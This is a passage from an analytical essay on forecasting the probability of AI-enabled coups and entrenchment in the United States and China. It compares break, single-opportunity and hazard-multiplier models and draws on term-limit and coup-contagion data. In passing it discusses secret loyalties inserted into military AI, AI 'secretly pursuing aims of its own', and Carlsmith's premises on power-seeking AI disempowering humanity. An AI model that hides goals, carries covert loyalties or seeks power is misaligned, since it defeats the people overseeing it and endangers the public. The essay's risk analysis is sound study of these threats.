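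Economists face the same difficulty. Hamilton notes in a 2016 survey that it is not clear how to use a change-point model to forecast beyond the end of the data. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) deals with this by allowing for new breaks during the forecast period and predicting them from the size and duration of past breaks. The paper applies the method to interest rates on US Treasury bills.

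Applied to AI, this approach assumes that future breaks will resemble past ones. The estimated changes after 1989 were between about 1.6-fold and 3.6-fold, whereas the worked example uses a 71-fold increase. A forecaster who expected AI to cause a break of the usual size would therefore choose a much lower h₂. But the main reason to expect a larger break is that AI could remove the need for human cooperation, which no past break did.

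Waiting for new data would not help much either. By the rule of three, ruling out a hazard of 0.05 would take 60 quiet years after a break. In the worked example, five quiet years would lower the probability of a past break only from 30% to 28%. The risk over the following five years would then be 6.3%, even if no further break were possible, because a country already in the high state would spend all five years there.

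### Choosing and revising the two numbers

The probability of a break and the hazard after it cannot be estimated from the data, so a forecaster has to choose both by judgement. It helps to split the probability of a break into the probability that the window opens during the forecast period and the probability that its opening changes the process that has kept seizures of power rare. If these are 60% and 50%, the probability of a break is 30%. Someone who expects powerful AI soon but trusts the safeguards can then set the first high and the second low.

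If the interwar years were the only dangerous break with the historical pattern since 1900, such breaks have occurred once in 125 years, which implies a 4% chance in any five-year period. With a later hazard of 0.05, that would give a total probability of only 0.8%. The count of breaks is crude because historians identify them after the fact and could easily choose others. Even so, anyone who uses 30% has to justify most of it with the argument about AI.

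People may find it easier to judge the hazard after a break as a length of time. A forecaster could ask how many years the high state would have to last for the chance of a seizure of power to reach 50%. A hazard of 0.05 implies about 14 years. An answer of four years implies a hazard of ln 2 ÷ 4, or 0.17, which raises the five-year probability in the worked example from 3.7% to 10%.

Past democracies provide another check on the choice of 0.05. Treisman estimates that Germany's hazard in 1932 was about 0.046, or 115 times America's in 2018, and that Chile's in 1972 was 0.11. Choosing 0.05 therefore assumes that a break would make the United States about as fragile as Germany was just before Hitler came to power. The comparison is approximate, since dropping three predictors with no significant effect lowers the German figure to about 0.03.

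The hazard after a break could be higher than in these cases, because plotters in Germany and Chile still needed many people's cooperation. But even if a seizure of power followed every break immediately, a 30% chance of a break could not produce a total probability much above 30%. If the break had no effect on the hazard, the total would be 0.35%. A forecaster who cannot choose between the table's three hazards can average the probabilities in the 30% column, which gives 4.3%.

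Years without an attempt should barely change these numbers, but a failed attempt should change them a lot. If attempts are equally likely to succeed in both states, they are 71 times as common in the high state. One failed attempt would then raise the probability that a break had already happened from 10% to 89%. But this result depends on a very low baseline. Anyone who counts the January 2021 attack on the Capitol as an attempt would have had to conclude that a break had probably occurred before AI could replace soldiers or officials. Raising h₁ might have been a better response.

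A forecaster can update on evidence about AI before anyone attempts to seize power. Suppose an army puts most of its combat forces under automated systems that one office controls, and the forecaster considers this three times as likely if a break is coming within five years as if it isn't. The odds of a break rise from 3:7 to 9:7, so its probability rises from 30% to 56%. The five-year probability of a seizure of power then rises from 3.7% to 6.7%, assuming the hazard after the break stays the same.

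## Treating the window as a single opportunity

The break model reduces the forecast to two numbers, but one of them is still an annual hazard. A single-opportunity model replaces annual rates with three probabilities:

p = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt).

The probability of an opportunity already includes the chance that the window opens, so a forecaster should not multiply by that chance again.

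### Davidson's two uncertain steps

Davidson reasoned in roughly this way in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025. Asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, with no end date, he said 10% but called the figure "very made up". A month earlier he had given the same 10% for a 30-year period, which suggests that he is thinking of the total risk from one dangerous episode rather than a risk that builds up year by year.

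He considered some of the steps fairly likely. He thought a very small number of companies would probably develop superintelligent AI. The government would then either take control of how it is used or leave that power with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks.

Davidson was less sure about two other steps. A key executive would have to decide to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into AI systems, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would then have to work, which would require the loyalty to spread into military systems and the AI not to be secretly pursuing aims of its own. He suggested 40% for each step, or 16% for the two together. For the overall probability to be 10%, the more likely steps would need a combined probability of about 63%, though he gave no figure for them.

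As he talked, Davidson wondered whether his estimate should be higher, and whether he should add two routes together, because either a president or a company could seize power. If each route has a 16% chance and they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84², or 29%. Adding them gives 32%, which double-counts the cases in which both would succeed. If both routes also depend on the same more likely steps, which together have a 63% chance, the total falls to about 18%.

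Giving both routes 16% is a simplification, because Davidson's two steps describe a company. A president could act openly, while a company would have to hide what it was doing from auditors, the military and its own staff. But a company has exclusive access to its best systems from the start, and a president would have to intervene to get that access.

The routes may not be independent either. Strict inspection of military AI could block both, which would bring the total closer to 16%. But an attempt by one group can also provoke an attempt by another. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a Freedom House report on presidents who evade term limits, describes two examples. In 2009 the Honduran military arrested and exiled President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to hold a referendum on abolishing term limits. In 2021 Guinea's army ousted Alpha Condé, who had used a new constitution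 to win a third term. On Davidson's figures, the president tries and fails in 24% of cases. If a failed attempt doubles the company's chance from 16% to 32%, the total rises from 29% to 33%.

### Converting the result into a hazard

Any single-opportunity probability p has an equivalent cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p). For 16%, it is 0.174. The hazards of independent routes add, so two 16% routes have a combined hazard of 0.349, which converts back to a probability of 29%.

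Spread over five years, a cumulative hazard of 0.174 is 0.035 a year, or 35 times the central American baseline rate of 0.1%. The highest of the earlier multipliers was 26. The central multiplier of 8 gave a five-year risk of 3.9%, about the same as two steps of 20% each. Someone who accepts both the multiplier of 8 and Davidson's two 40% steps therefore has to explain the gap. The two may differ because Davidson's steps describe a company coup, which has no historical rate to multiply.

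The two methods can always give the same probability for a window of one length, but their results differ when the length changes. If the window lasts ten years instead of five, a single-opportunity model still gives 16%, while a constant hazard gives 29%, the same as if there were a second independent route. The choice of method also affects how much closing the window early helps. Under a constant hazard, cutting the window from five years to two reduces the risk from 16% to 6.7%. In a single-opportunity model, cutting the window short reduces the risk only if it prevents the opportunity from arising.

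### One decisive advantage or repeated chances

A longer window adds risk only if later years bring something new. Suppose a seizure of power needs a willing leader and a workable plan, each with a 40% probability, and the window contains several chances to try.

| Number of chances | New leader and new conditions each time | Same leader, new conditions | Same leader, same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
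| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 26% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| 10 | 83% | 40% | 16% |

If each chance brings new leaders and new conditions, the risk grows as it would under a constant hazard. If nothing changes, ten chances carry no more risk than one, because the 16% reflects uncertainty about facts that stay the same. The middle case assumes that a leader who fails can try again. Many can't, but Davidson notes that Venezuela's head of state became an autocrat even though his opponents had jailed him for a time.

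Treating the window as a single opportunity makes more sense if one company gets far ahead of the others, or if a government decides only once whom its automated forces will obey. Davidson told AXRP that automating the government and military will determine which side the AI systems take in a constitutional crisis. If that doesn't change afterward, most of the risk comes when officials install the systems, and later years add little.

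Repeated chances to seize power are more plausible if several companies stay close in capability or the people in charge change. A five-year window contains one or two American presidential inaugurations. The military is also unlikely to install all its AI at once. Davidson expects hundreds of systems controlling different equipment, and each purchase could give someone another chance to insert a secret loyalty and reviewers another chance to find one. Even years later, a new testing method might expose a secret loyalty in a stored copy of an old model.

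A hybrid model can allow for both effects with a hazard that rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as safeguards spread. One simple curve is

h(t) = A × t × exp(−t/τ) ÷ τ²,

where t is the number of years since the danger began, τ is the year in which the hazard peaks, and A is the cumulative hazard if the curve runs on for ever. After T years the cumulative hazard is

H = A × [1 − (1 + T/τ) × exp(−T/τ)].

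The next table uses a peak at two years and A = 0.245, a value chosen so that all three models give 16% over five years. With these values, the hybrid's hazard peaks at 4.5% a year.

| Length of the window | Single opportunity | Constant hazard | Hazard that rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 years | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 years | 16% | 29% | 21% |
| 20 years | 16% | 50% | 22% |

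The hybrid behaves like a constant hazard over short periods and like a single opportunity over long ones. It suits a forecaster who expects the danger to fade gradually, but it requires them to choose another number by judgement, the date of the peak.

The models also imply different risks after quiet years. After three quiet years of a five-year window, a constant hazard leaves a 6.7% risk for the last two. A single opportunity that was equally likely to come at any time leaves 7.1%. But if the opportunity could come only in the last two years, the risk is still 16%, and if it has already passed, the risk is zero. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether anyone has yet had the means to seize power, as well as whether anyone has tried.

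### How multiplied stages go wrong

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the same form, with more stages, to estimate the probability of a different risk, that AI systems outside human control will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The estimate excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so it does not cover coups. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the paper's premises to its superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers.

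| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
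| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate from 5% to over 10%. The product ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. Errors compound over six stages, so if every probability were a tenth too low, the product would be only 53% of its correct value. A version with three premises also gave about 5%, but this is a weak test because Carlsmith deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

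Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used the same three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. This result differs from the 5% estimate only because the input probabilities differ.

When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, they gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. Part of the gap may come from combining different people's answers. If one forecaster gives two stages 80% each and another gives them 20% each, their products are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging each stage first, then multiplying, gives 25%.

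Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the tendency of such products to come out too low. People don't revise the probabilities of later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones coming true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

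Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 74%. Using 74% for those two stages together would have raised the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. Trump's win doesn't prove either forecast wrong, and the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. The clearer mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50% each even on the assumption that Trump had passed the first four.

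The same mistake could affect Davidson's two steps. Suppose that institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, an attempt has a 60% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 60% chance of succeeding. If they are strong, both chances are 20%. The probability of a successful attempt is then the average of 36% and 4%, which is 20%. Multiplying the average for each step, 40%, would give only 16%. An attempt is evidence that institutions are weak, so the forecaster should raise the chance of success from 40% to 50% once someone has tried.

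Omitted routes can matter even more. Max Harms, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger separately put the risk from people misusing AI at 8%, so quoting 2.6% as the total risk from AI would leave out the larger part. Carlsmith likewise treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for cases that do not fit his premises.

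Staged estimates can still be useful. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), argues that they work if the forecaster conditions each stage on the earlier ones and checks for other routes. His main example is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates how many people complete each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But forecasters of AI-enabled coups lack the data that businesses get from observing thousands of customers at each step, because no such coup has been observed.

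Dividing a forecast into years can make it too high, whereas dividing it into stages can make it too low. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of a century, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century. It is sensible to use few stages, estimate the total directly as well, and look for the cause of any large difference.

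### Checking the steps against term limits

We can test the attempt and success steps against historical data that count opportunities as well as attempts. Coup datasets don't count opportunities, because nobody knows how many officers could have tried. Term limits provide a better count, because every president who reaches the end of the last permitted term has an opportunity to overstay, on a date known in advance.

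*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 term expirations in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 and found 60 attempts to evade the limit, 67% of which succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made an attempt. (The 60 attempts are only 26% of the 234 expirations, presumably because some presidents left office early.) Multiplying a third by two-thirds gives a 22% chance that a president with this opportunity overstayed, compared with Davidson's 16%.

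However, overstaying is much milder than a lasting seizure of power. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia won an extra term by amending the constitution, then tried for another and failed. The presidents amended the constitution, replaced it, persuaded courts to reinterpret it, delayed elections or found a successor they could control, but none ignored the constitution outright.

The average also combines countries with very different rates. When Versteeg and colleagues leave out the strongest democracies, the share of presidents who tried rises from a third to about half. If none of the 60 attempts took place in those democracies, the two shares imply that about 60 of their presidents had the opportunity and didn't take it. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 5% on the share who would try. A single attempt would raise that limit to about 8%.

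Even the historical limit of 8% is far below Davidson's 40%, but his estimate covers any key executive acting at any point. If ten people had an opportunity and each had an independent 5% chance of trying, the probability that at least one would try is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. For a single president, 40% would mean that AI had made an attempt at least five times as likely as it was historically. A forecaster should decide how many people the attempt step covers before choosing its probability.

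Ghana's former president Jerry Rawlings admitted that he wanted to overstay his term but never tried because he knew it would not work. Versteeg and colleagues rightly leave him out of their count of attempts, but his is a rare documented case of the deterrence that a large multiplier requires.

Widespread popular resistance stopped the president in the vast majority of failed attempts. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court to stop one. AI that made resistance ineffective could therefore remove the main obstacle, but 67% of attempts succeeded without such AI, so the success rate could rise by a factor of 1.5 at most.

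The success rate also depends on who tries. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by constitutional amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a term that way failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the most powerful presidents choose abolition and weaker ones ask for less. If AI led hesitant leaders to try, their success rate might be well below 67% unless AI also made them stronger.

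A count of successful leaders can't replace this kind of study. Grothe and Vaughan find that current heads of state in at least 36 countries have changed term limits or benefited from such changes. Freedom House rates over 85% of these countries "not free" and the rest "partly free". These ratings describe the countries after the change, and some may have been freer before it, so the lack of "free" countries on the list doesn't show that free countries are safe. The count also leaves out failures such as Macky Sall's attempt to delay Senegal's 2024 election.

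As an illustration, if an American president had a 60% chance of getting an opportunity to seize power, a 10% chance of attempting it given that opportunity, and the historical success rate of 67%, the overall risk would be 4%. This is about the same as the five-year risk with a multiplier of 8. Raising only the chance of an attempt to Davidson's 40% gives 16%.

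## Combining the risk across the leading AI states

The estimates so far cover one country at a time, usually the United States. A forecaster may also want the probability of a lasting seizure of power in at least one leading AI state, or in every one. If two states each have a 10% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of a lasting seizure in at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the chance of one in both is 0.1², or 1%. The first figure matters most to someone who thinks a single AI-enabled dictatorship could dominate the rest of the world, and the second to someone who fears a world in which no leading state can change its rulers.

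Historical coup rates are averages over nearly 200 countries, so they don't show whether the risks in different countries coincide. Among 200 countries, seven successful coups every year and 70 every tenth year both average 3.5% a year. Researchers report the average because the chances of at least one coup and of a coup in every country aren't useful for a group that large. At 3.5% a year, 200 independent countries would have a 99.9% chance of at least one successful coup in a year and practically no chance of 200. When only two or three states matter, a forecaster also needs to know whether their risks coincide.

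### Which states lead

The United States and China have far more AI computing power than any other country. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to the group, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025. In a chart that Poleg made from the group's database in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

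The gap between the two leaders is also large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. China's national total is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of it and are equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s.

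China is much closer in other respects. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge China and the G7+ countries to be at parity in AI models, and China to be dominant in connected devices. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that China was quite far ahead in physical robots. A ruler who wants to replace soldiers and police needs machines as well as computing power, so a sevenfold gap in computing does not show that an AI-enabled seizure of power will become possible much later in China.

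The forecaster has to choose which states to include before combining their risks, because each extra state raises the chance of at least one seizure of power and lowers the chance that every state has one. Russia is a doubtful candidate because it has far less AI capacity than the two leaders. Its risk may still depend on China's progress, since Davidson expects China to eventually sell powerful AI to other autocracies.

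### Different events in each state

In the United States, the event being estimated is a lasting seizure of power, by a coup or an incumbent takeover. In China, which already lacks effective checks on its leader, the main danger is entrenchment. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are "at very large risk of an executive coup", his term for an incumbent takeover, because their leaders have already taken at least half the necessary steps. He added that in China such a coup might only cement the existing system. He gave no figure for China, but he evidently considers its risk higher than the 10% he gave for the United States.

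Suppose that China's risk is 40%, an illustrative number, and America's is 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one event is 46% and the chance of both is 4%. Most of the 46% comes from China, so someone who saw only the combined figure would learn little about the danger to American democracy. The forecaster should report each state's probability next to the combined one and say which event each number covers.

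### Why the risks might be linked

Both countries depend on some of the same technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore delay the window in both countries, though not equally, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks. Methods also spread between countries, so once engineers know how to make an army's AI reliably obey one person, or reliably refuse illegal orders, the same method could work in either.

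The timing of the two windows is also linked. If AI cannot replace soldiers anywhere by 2036, neither state faces that danger before then. If it can, Davidson thinks China might have systems as powerful as America's a few years later. A forecast that ends soon after the American window opens could therefore miss most of China's risk.

Rivalry between the United States and China could raise the risk in both countries at once. Davidson told AXRP that tension with China could lead the United States to rush AI into its military. The same tension would give China's leaders a reason to hurry and an excuse to dismiss objections.

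A takeover in one state could also change the risk in the other. Davidson thinks an American dictator might be more aggressive abroad than a government with divided power. He also describes a scenario in which the US avoids a coup at home, gets far ahead and installs its allies in other countries, for example by selling AI systems with secret loyalties. Dictatorship in one country has ended democracy in others before, as in the German invasions that followed Hitler's rise to power.

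Some links between the countries could make their risks move in opposite directions. If one American company gains an overwhelming lead, its chief executive has a better chance of seizing power, while China's leaders have weaker AI to entrench themselves with. A takeover in one country might also frighten the other into adopting safeguards.

### Whether coups spread

Imitation is the link that political scientists have studied most. Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, fitted three statistical models to worldwide and regional counts of coups from 1946 to 1970. They concluded that coups affected the probability of later coups elsewhere, and suggested that news of one coup encouraged others.

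Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that these methods could not separate contagion from shared circumstances. If coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup is ten times as likely to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if plotters ignore events abroad. The earlier study did not control for such differences.

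Miller and colleagues therefore controlled for each region's general level of coups and for changes over time. They varied everything else they were unsure about, including the other control variables and how long a foreign coup could have an effect (one, two, five or ten years). They also tried seven ways of linking countries, such as region, shared borders, alliances, language and trade. Of nearly 1.2 million estimates, only 2.1% were positive and statistically significant, about what chance would produce if coups had no effect on one another. The links weighted by trade came closest to showing contagion, with 80% of estimates positive, but only about one in six was significant. Protests and transitions to democracy, by contrast, did spread.

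Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) objects that statistical tests usually look for imitation within about three years. Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952, and the coups they probably inspired came six years later in Iraq, ten in Yemen and 17 in Libya. Miller and colleagues' ten-year window answers part of this objection, but a few slow imitators would be hard to detect among hundreds of coups. Governments also guard against coups after seeing them abroad, which could hide some imitation. Miller and colleagues tested one such precaution and found that rulers tend to divide their armies into more separate organisations after coups in their region. But the number of organisations did not predict coup attempts, and the results were essentially the same in countries where that number had not changed, so this precaution is unlikely to be hiding any contagion.

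Miller and colleagues explain their result by arguing that officers already know how to stage a coup and so have little to learn from foreign ones. That explanation may not hold for AI. Nobody has yet seized a country with AI, so other leaders would learn a great deal from the first success about whether it can work, and legislatures and courts would learn just as much about what to prevent.

The evidence for shared conditions is better. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) points out that an "epidemic" of coups can come from circumstances countries share, without spreading from one country to the next. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) examines a 12-month period with six successful coups and three failed ones, and attributes the cluster to simultaneous attempts in countries that were already coup-prone. It also finds that international norms against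 coups have eroded, which is a condition many countries share.

Democratic decline also seems to come in waves. V-Dem's forecasters found that the share of countries suffering an adverse transition averaged about 4% but reached 10% at its worst. If some 170 countries each had an independent 4% risk, a share as high as 10% would occur about one time in a thousand. Many of these transitions are much milder than a seizure of power, and none of this evidence concerns two rival great powers. But the evidence suggests starting with a model of shared conditions and treating imitation as a smaller addition.

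### A shared-shock model

Suppose that some condition affecting both states, such as a military crisis between them, arises with probability q. State 1 has a risk of a₁ if the condition arises and b₁ if it doesn't, and state 2 has risks of a₂ and b₂. Once the forecaster knows whether the condition holds, the two risks are independent. The total risk for each state is

pᵢ = q × aᵢ + (1 − q) × bᵢ.

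The chance that both fall is

P(both) = q × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − q) × b₁ × b₂,

and the chance that at least one falls is

P(at least one) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both).

The table applies these formulas to two states with a total risk of 10% each. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Assumption | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 19% | 1% |
| 20% chance of a condition that raises each risk from 5% to 30% | 18% | 2% |
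| 20% chance of a condition that raises each risk from zero to 50% | 15% | 5% |
| 10% chance of a condition that makes both events certain | 10% | 10% |

The last two columns add up to 20%, the sum of the separate risks, so every percentage point that correlation adds to the chance of both events comes off the chance of at least one. If the risks depend on a shared condition that raises each from zero to 50%, rather than being independent, four points shift. This cuts the chance of at least one event by about a fifth but makes the chance of both five times as high. With three such states, the chance of at least one event would drop from 27% to 17.5%, while the chance of all three would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%.

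If neither state is at risk without the shared condition, the formula for both simplifies to

P(both) = p₁ × p₂ ÷ q.

For a given risk in each state, a shared condition that is unlikely but very dangerous creates more correlation than one that is likely but only moderately dangerous. If the only shared condition is that AI becomes capable enough by the forecast date, and that has an 80% chance, the probability of both events rises only from 1% to 1.25%. If the condition is instead a worldwide break with the historical pattern that has a 30% chance, the probability rises to 3.3%.

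The same model can produce negative correlation. Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of getting far ahead, and that getting ahead raises its own risk from 2% to 18% and lowers China's from 18% to 2%. Each state still has a total risk of 10%, but the chance of a seizure of power in both is about 0.4%, and the chance in at least one is 19.6%.

If a takeover in one state makes a takeover in the other more likely, the chance of both rises but the chance of at least one does not, because the effect begins only after the first takeover. Suppose the American period of risk comes first, with a 10% chance of a takeover, and China's risk is 10% if American democracy survives and 30% if it doesn't. The chance of at least one takeover is still 19%, as it would be with two independent 10% risks, while the chance of both rises from 1% to 3% and China's total risk rises from 10% to 12%. A forecaster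 whose estimate for China already allows for what might happen in America should not add this effect again.

### Setting limits without data

The correlation cannot be estimated from the states that matter, because there are only two of them and perhaps only one window. Even the final outcome would reveal little. Compare independent risks with the shared condition that raises each risk from zero to 50%:

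| Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state falls | 81% | 85% |
| Exactly one falls | 18% | 10% |
| Both fall | 1% | 5% |

If neither state fell, the evidence would barely favour one model over the other. If exactly one fell, it would favour independence by a factor of 1.8. There would be fairly strong evidence of a link only if both fell, which would be too late for the forecast to be useful.

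Data from other countries do not solve the problem. Researchers can estimate an average correlation across the 19,900 pairs that two hundred countries form, but most of those pairs have little in common with two nuclear-armed rivals racing to develop the same technology.

Whatever the correlation between the two risks, the chance of both seizures cannot exceed the smaller risk, and the chance of at least one must lie between the larger risk and the sum of the two. If each state has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one seizure is between 10% and 20%, and the chance of both is between zero and 10%. If the risk is 10% for the United States and 40% for China, the chance of at least one is between 40% and 50%, and the chance of both is again between zero and 10%. Ignoring correlation is therefore tolerable when estimating the chance of at least one seizure, but it could make the estimate for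 both badly wrong.

A forecaster can narrow the range by estimating how likely entrenchment in China would be if someone had already seized lasting power in the United States. Multiplying that estimate by the 10% risk for the United States gives the probability of both. If the estimate is 40%, the same as China's overall risk, the two events are independent, and the probability is 4% for both and 46% for at least one. If the estimate is 80%, the probability of both rises to 8% and the probability of at least one falls to 42%.

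Reversing the condition gives a useful check on the 80%. If the chance of both is 8% and China's risk is 40%, the chance of a seizure of power in the United States, given entrenchment in China, is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%, which is double the overall American risk. A forecaster who thinks events in China could not be linked to an increase that large has to lower the 80%.

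## A complete estimate and its sensitivity to each choice

A forecast for the United States alone is enough to show how the steps fit together, because adding a second country would change the question but not the method. The event is American democracy falling below V-Dem's threshold for electoral democracy during a five-year window in which AI can replace most soldiers or officials. A coup or an incumbent takeover would count, as would a breakdown that the country later reversed.

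### One estimate from start to finish

The baseline rate is 0.0007 (0.07%) a year, Treisman's estimate from V-Dem's data. It replaces the 0.1% used in most of the earlier examples because anyone can check a published figure, while the 0.1% is a judgement based on several records. Treisman's rate may be too low, since about twice as many democracies failed in V-Dem's data after 2000 as his simplest model predicted. American democracy is old enough for simple compounding to work, so five years at this rate give a cumulative hazard of 0.0035 and a probability of 0.35%.

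The hazard multiplier is 5. It lies between 2, which the record of coups directly supports, and 8, which assumes that AI can replace most participants in a strongly defended country. The window of five years is slightly longer than the four in which Davidson expects the danger to come and go. Both numbers are illustrative. Multiplying 0.0035 by 5 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0175, and

1 − exp(−0.0175) = 1.7%.

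Without AI the risk would be 0.35%, so AI adds about 1.4 percentage points.

The 1.7% estimate is conditional on the window opening. For a forecast from 2027 through 2036, with the illustrative opening dates used earlier, the risk from the window years alone falls to about 1.3%. Adding the ordinary risk in the other years happens to bring the total back to 1.7%.

A lasting seizure of power is less likely than a breakdown. If, for illustration, half of the breakdowns in the window led to lasting rule, the five-year risk of a lasting seizure would be 0.9%.

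With a baseline of 0.1% and a multiplier of 8, the five-year risk of breakdown is 3.9% instead of 1.7%, and the same person could reasonably defend either pair of inputs.

### How far each input moves the result

The table varies all three inputs. The baselines are Treisman's estimates from Polity, V-Dem and Freedom House.

| Annual baseline rate | Multiplier | 3-year window | 5-year window | 10-year window |
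|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.0004 | 5 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.0004 | 25 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.0007 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.7% |
| 0.0007 | 5 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.0007 | 25 | 5.1% | 8.4% | 16% |
| 0.006 | 1 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.006 | 5 | 8.6% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.006 | 25 | 36% | 53% | 78% |

The cumulative hazard is the product of the baseline, the multiplier and the window, so the input with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest values changes the estimate most. That input is the multiplier, with a ratio of 25, followed by the baseline at 15 and the window at 3.3.

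This ranking depends on the ranges used, and the baseline's range depends on Freedom House's 0.006, which measures a milder event than a breakdown. Without that figure, the two remaining baselines differ by a factor of 1.75, and the baseline drops from second place to last. If we instead use the range recommended earlier, 0.04% to 0.4%, the baseline varies by a factor of ten and stays second. The multiplier ranks first in every case because there is little evidence to narrow its range.

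Someone who mainly worries about underestimating the risk may rank the inputs differently. The highest multiplier raises the 1.7% estimate to 8.4%, the longest window raises it to 3.4%, and the highest baseline raises it to 14%. The baseline has the largest effect because 0.0007 is near the bottom of its range, while 5 is in the middle of the multiplier's range on a ratio scale.

The table also doesn't show the effect of a missing input, because it varies only the numbers already in the model. Neither the historical baseline nor the multiplier of 5 covers routes with no precedent, such as a takeover by the head of an AI company. Adding the earlier illustrative hazard of 0.7% a year for such routes would triple the result, from 1.7% to 5.1%.

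### Three models, matched and unmatched

The multiplier, break and single-opportunity models gave quite different results for the United States, but each example used different assumptions about AI. To see how much the choice of model matters, a forecaster can first choose inputs for which all three give the same result.

The multiplier model gives 1.7% over five years. The break model gives the same result if there is a 50% chance that the hazard rises to 0.0063, about nine times the baseline, as soon as the window opens, and a 50% chance that it stays at the baseline. The average of nine and one is five, so the expected multiplier is the same as in the multiplier model. The single-opportunity model also gives 1.7% if there is a 2.6% chance that someone makes an attempt during the window and attempts succeed 67% of the time, the historical rate for presidents who tried to evade term limits.

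The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else the same.

| Situation | Multiplier | Break | Single opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year window | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Three-year window | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Ten-year window | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Five-year window, baseline twice as high | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Next five years, after a failed attempt | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0% if nobody can try again |

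These differences come from the form of the models. Two forecasters who both estimate 1.7% can find out whether they disagree about form by asking each other how a ten-year window would change their estimates. If one says it wouldn't, they can look for evidence on whether later years would bring new leaders, new AI systems or new chances to seize power.

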